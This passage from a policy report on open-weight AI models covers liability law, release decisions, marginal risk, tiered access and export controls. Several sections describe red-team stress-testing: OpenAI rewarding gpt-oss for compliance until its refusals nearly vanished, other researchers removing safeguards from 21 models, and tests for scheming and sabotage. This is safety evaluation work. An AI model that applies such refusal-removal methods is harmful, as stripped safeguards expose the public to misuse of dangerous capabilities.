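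The directive does not cover some harms, including financial loss and discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss how difficult it is to assign responsibility without it. Parliament is divided on whether to try again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovative.

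### American law

The closest American counterparts to the AI Act's rules for the most capable models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers must report serious safety incidents and must publish a report when they release such a model, including by publishing its weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

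SB 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold of computing operations, counting both the original training and later changes such as fine-tuning. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. So the law doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model with modest computing, however much the change affects safety. It also doesn't cover Llama 3.1 405B, whose training fell below the threshold.

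New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. State authorities enforce both laws with fines, and neither law was written to compensate victims.

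Another Californian law, AB 2013, does apply to people who fine-tune models. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and it treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does. Those who fine-tune describe the data they used. This avoids the weakness of the EU's computing test, although their summary doesn't cover the original training data.

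An injured person would usually have to rely on ordinary tort law. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and whether its failure to do so caused the injury. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals, so developers and recipients can hardly call that effect unforeseeable now.

Two New York cases about machine guards suggest how courts might treat a recipient's changes. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was hurt after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a design that somebody else had substantially altered. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenage worker after somebody had removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may still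 have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Some other states, including New Jersey, are more willing to hold a manufacturer responsible for changes it should have foreseen.

By analogy, the developer of an open-weight model might not answer for a recipient's decision to remove its refusals, but might have to warn that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them. The warning would help a careful company that planned to train on tax forms, but it wouldn't stop a criminal. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between the first party's carelessness and the harm, unless the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless.

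Some American courts judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

a precaution is required if B < ΔP × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP the reduction in the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a training-data filter costs $1 million and the possible loss is $1 billion. If the filter lowers the probability of harm by 0.2 percentage points, it prevents $2 million of expected loss, and a developer who omits it is careless. If it lowers the probability by only 0.05 points, it prevents $500,000 of expected loss, which is less than its cost, so it is not required. The parties would dispute ΔP, which is small if attackers could use another model just as easily.

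Product liability is another possibility. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The judge also let her pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never reached a jury. A developer that only posts weights online takes no part in building anyone's product, and a claimant would have to show that the model itself was defective.

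### Where the duty should fall

The argument for placing more duty on the original developer is strongest for faults that come from pretraining. Only the developer can search or filter the pretraining data, and one correction benefits everyone who later downloads the model. Suppose a fault would cost the developer €20,000 to fix, but would cost each of 1,000 recipients €500 to find and work around. Together the recipients would spend €500,000, and some would still miss the fault.

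California nearly adopted a strong version of this approach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent a model or its derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. Responsibility would have passed to a recipient only after it spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning that used a very large amount of computing. The bill would therefore have covered the cheap changes that the one-third test misses. Opponents objected that no developer can control what strangers do with a downloaded model, and that the risk of liability would discourage open releases. This objection is much stronger where a recipient deliberately makes a model dangerous than where the developer's own data was at fault.

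The recipient chooses the use, knows who could be hurt and can test the finished product. It also earns revenue that can pay for insurance. Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses and their effects over technical features of models, because the same model may write children's stories and screen tenants. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the AlienChat case, in which a Chinese court took a similar view. The court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. It found that the fault lay with them, not the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

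Holding recipients solely responsible works badly when they are anonymous or have no money, and it is unfair when they could not have discovered the fault. For example, a small company that followed good practice could be ruined by a poisoned training document it had no way to find. This approach may also give the developer less reason to check its data.

Hosts include sites that distribute files and companies that run models for customers. Gomes proposes liability for platforms that host models without verified safeguards. This makes sense for companies that run models, since they can monitor requests and close accounts much as an original developer can. A site with millions of files cannot test each one thoroughly, and a general duty to do so might lead it to delete lawful research models. A narrower duty to act on credible reports, and on models openly advertised for crime, would be easier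 to meet. Under EU law, a hosting site that knows about illegal content must already act promptly to keep its protection from liability.

Duties could also depend on what each party knows. The original developer would have to account for its data, and the recipient for its examples, tests and use. If either refused, a court would draw conclusions against it. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules partly provide for this. In the Belgian case, the developer would have to disclose what its training data contained about the medicine, and the company would have to show that it had checked the doses its product gave. This works only if the developer kept its records and a court can reach it. If an anonymous account uploaded the base model, the company would be the only party left to sue.

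## How do developers and governments decide what to release?

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. It must therefore make its most important safety decision before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

Testing before release is more valuable when a model can't be withdrawn afterwards, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $500 million of harm. Another month of testing would find the fault half the time, but the delay would cost users $2 million in lost benefits. For an open-weight release, the testing would prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million = $2.5 million, so it is worth the delay. The developer of a hosted model could withdraw it when the fault appeared. If that prevented nine tenths of the harm, the month of testing would reduce the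 expected loss by only $250,000, and launching at once would be better.

The developer also has to consider what people may make from the model it publishes. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test covers one version of a model, while people may later use derivatives that would have failed it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that explains a dangerous subject no better than a library book adds little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, turned this idea into a six-step method. The analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people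 could defend against it, and states the assumptions.

Email filters catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, which limits how much a model adds to the risk of fraud. Fine-tuning an image generator to make sexual pictures of a particular person is a newer danger with fewer defences.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models, but close to Claude Mythos Preview on some tests. The second comparison is reassuring only if criminals could already use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since its defences may be poor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) adds that comparing results across developers requires a shared baseline,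 which is often hard to establish.

### How small steps add up

If R₀ is the risk before any release and Rₙ the risk after the nth, the marginal risk of each release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. Adding up N releases gives

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_N − R_N₋₁) = R_N − R₀

Releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 1%, and developers will publish any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. After 20 releases that each add the full 0.2 points, the chance is 5%, even though every developer followed the rule. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

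When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its own researchers gave the same warning. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any single release raising it sharply. Open-weight models have since improved a great deal. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, in a different test, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

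Comparing a release with the best closed models has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier, so as closed models improve, increasingly capable open models will qualify for light checks. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their release threshold.

A fixed limit keeps small increases in risk from adding up to a large one. But once a rival has published a model that exceeds the limit, holding back a similar one prevents little extra harm. Marginal risk is a good measure of how much harm one developer can prevent by waiting, but somebody also has to track the total risk, and no single developer has much reason to do so.

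### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. Earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after modifying it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

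In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks, a "High" level in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful extra help to create a known biological threat. The hypothetical attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles, with access to a terminal and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions.

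They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
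| Finding errors in biological protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols not found online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
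| Simulated network attacks without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models in the same way. But the tests may also understate it, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

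The hacking result was also likely to become outdated quickly. Fine-tuning hardly improved the model, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Better training methods can fix such faults, and people can apply those methods to weights published years earlier. A worst-case test therefore measures only what one team could extract at the time, and later teams may extract more.

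OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. One was METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reports that it made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, although METR's table lists eight as implemented. The changes included fixing a version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance.

METR's main criticism is that OpenAI did not disclose its internal thresholds for High in biology and chemistry, or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI said it had set these thresholds in advance. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model came to High. The gap may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

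The review was also limited to changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one cut, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The review also excluded richer actors, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result. Everyone else would then have a more capable starting point than the model OpenAI tested.

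### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company made that decision. Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly considered whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

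The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it, and ordinary misuse, including by agents that use tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities.

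Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling would probably add little to the danger from open-weight models that people could already download. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. These questions usefully supplement a comparison of scores, because a model can increase misuse by being cheaper or simpler to use, even if it contains no new knowledge.

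The conclusion is still relative to existing open models, which were improving fast. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training used data generated by such models, including Kimi K2.5, so some similarity to them is unsurprising. Thinking Machines accepts that a release is not justified just because the model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It says a developer must also ask whether defenders are ready, and should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

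### Options between closed and open

Developers can learn about a model by widening access in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes offering the model through a hosted service first, then publishing the weights if the developer is confident that the risk is minimal. People who would have used the weights have to wait for them and may never get them.

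| Option | What the developer can learn | What recipients give up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored hosted access | What people ask for, and which tricks defeat the safeguards | Private use, protection from updates or withdrawal, and access to the weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how its behaviour changes | Private training examples, and any method the service does not offer |
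| Vetted partners first | What experts can make the model do, and what defenders need to repair | All access, unless the developer selects them |
| Downloads for verified researchers | Who holds copies, and what they find | Anonymity, and freedom to pass the model on |
| Delayed weights | The results of further tests, and faults that appear in hosted use | Time |

Z.ai gave vetted partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed its general release. Thinking Machines withheld the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing the model, and published them by the end of July.

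Özcan and colleagues compare verified downloads to the way medical researchers get data from the UK Biobank, which checks who they are and requires them to keep the data secure. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without handling its weights. Both approaches cost money to run, and a sandbox may not support experiments its designers did not foresee.

Losing privacy matters most to people who work with confidential material. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

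Hosted use also gives developers only a partial picture of what will happen after release. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 conversations and find no serious misuse. The true rate is then probably below 3 in 10,000, but only among people who know that the host can see them, and someone planning a crime can wait until the weights are released. Hosted access can reveal ordinary faults and weak safeguards, but the developer still needs worst-case fine-tuning to find out what happens once the safeguards are removed.

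### Tiers tied to capability

Developers now use different thresholds for deciding which models are safe to release. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4, a closed model, as potentially posing a high risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek published an updated R1 that outperformed Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of dangerous skills, but without a common standard nobody could say whether Anthropic was too cautious or DeepSeek too lax.

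Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign every model to one of three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them. Models for research and business could be open or gated, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. The third tier covers models at or near the frontier. Nobody could publish their weights, and approved organisations would use them through a controlled service that logs their use.

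An assessor would rate a model's capability, how independently it acts, how serious its field of use is, and its purpose and safety record. The model's overall tier would be the highest it receives on any of these. A model with modest capability that can run for long periods with authority to act on outside systems could therefore belong in the top tier, and a developer could not lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

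This scheme has the advantage of judging models by what they can do, so small models for schools would escape rules meant for hacking agents. But one of its tests, whether people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, would be very hard to pass. A model that fails gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer has better evidence. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, so a strict assessor would restrict many models besides the most capable ones.

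The top tier is also defined partly by how close a model is to the frontier, which moves. If assessors let models drop a tier as newer ones overtake them, the problem of small steps returns. The proposal needs wide international support too, because withholding a model in one country offers little protection if a developer elsewhere releases an equally capable one.

### The 2026 dispute over testing

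In 2024 a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Pressure to act grew in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listing them would in effect have stopped American companies from using their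 models without a licence.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

The letter's best argument is that open weights lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier, because many companies can compete to host, adapt and apply the same model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that restrictions would leave the rest of the world building on Chinese models, much as the internet came to run on the free operating system Linux. The letter also claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders.

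Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He said Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

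Amodei's strongest argument against the letter is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Broad access would then help attackers more than defenders. Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release, and accepts that the testing would have to be global and include China.

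Critics saw mandatory testing as effectively a ban. Masnick wrote in a headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

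A testing requirement could amount to a ban on open release, depending on how the test treats safeguards. If a closed model and an open model had the same dangerous skill, the closed one could pass because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. The open one would fail if the tester first removed its refusals, as an attacker would. These results would reflect a real difference in risk, so the rule is not necessarily unfair, but critics are right that it would act as a ban above a certain level of capability. More models would cross that level each year unless developers found limits that survive release, such as better training-data filtering.

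A company's commercial interests are a poor guide to whether it is right. Anthropic would gain from rules that restrict open models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. Yet Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, and they signed the letter.

The government opted for voluntary reviews instead of mandatory testing. In June Trump signed an order allowing officials access to certain models up to 30 days before release, and on 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) report that the framework left out American open-weight models. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that it covered closed American models with state-of-the-art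 hacking skills, and that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

The exemption spares small developers and research groups a burden that would achieve little while their models lag behind the most capable ones. It also limits the reviews to models that a company can still fix or withdraw after release. The provision for later review helps only if officials notice a jump in capability before the weights are public.

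The US government has been slow to say more about open-weight models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies. The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

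### What export controls can reach

Governments can also restrict foreign access to a technology. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic later restored Fable 5.

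The directive was blunt but effective, because Anthropic held the weights and could switch off the service. A company that had built its business on Fable 5 lost the model overnight, which shows why some customers want their own copies of the weights.

The same order would have had little effect on published weights. The developer could stop offering the file, but copies would already be in other countries. American export rules also generally exempt published technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some very large models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

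Export controls work better before a model's weights are published. A government can control unpublished weights, or the chips that a developer needs to train its next model. Amodei argues that chip controls are the most efficient way to slow Chinese developers and would indirectly limit the open-weight models they can produce. Chip controls do much less to stop people from adapting an existing model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but ten are enough to hold GLM-5.3, and ten are far easier to smuggle or rent.

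China has also proposed controls. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that a draft published on 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the American directive, which cut off foreign users of a hosted service.

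The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Existing downloads of Qwen or Kimi would therefore be unaffected. A developer that wanted to publish a new model using a listed technology might need permission first, which would let the government block the release before the weights became public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.
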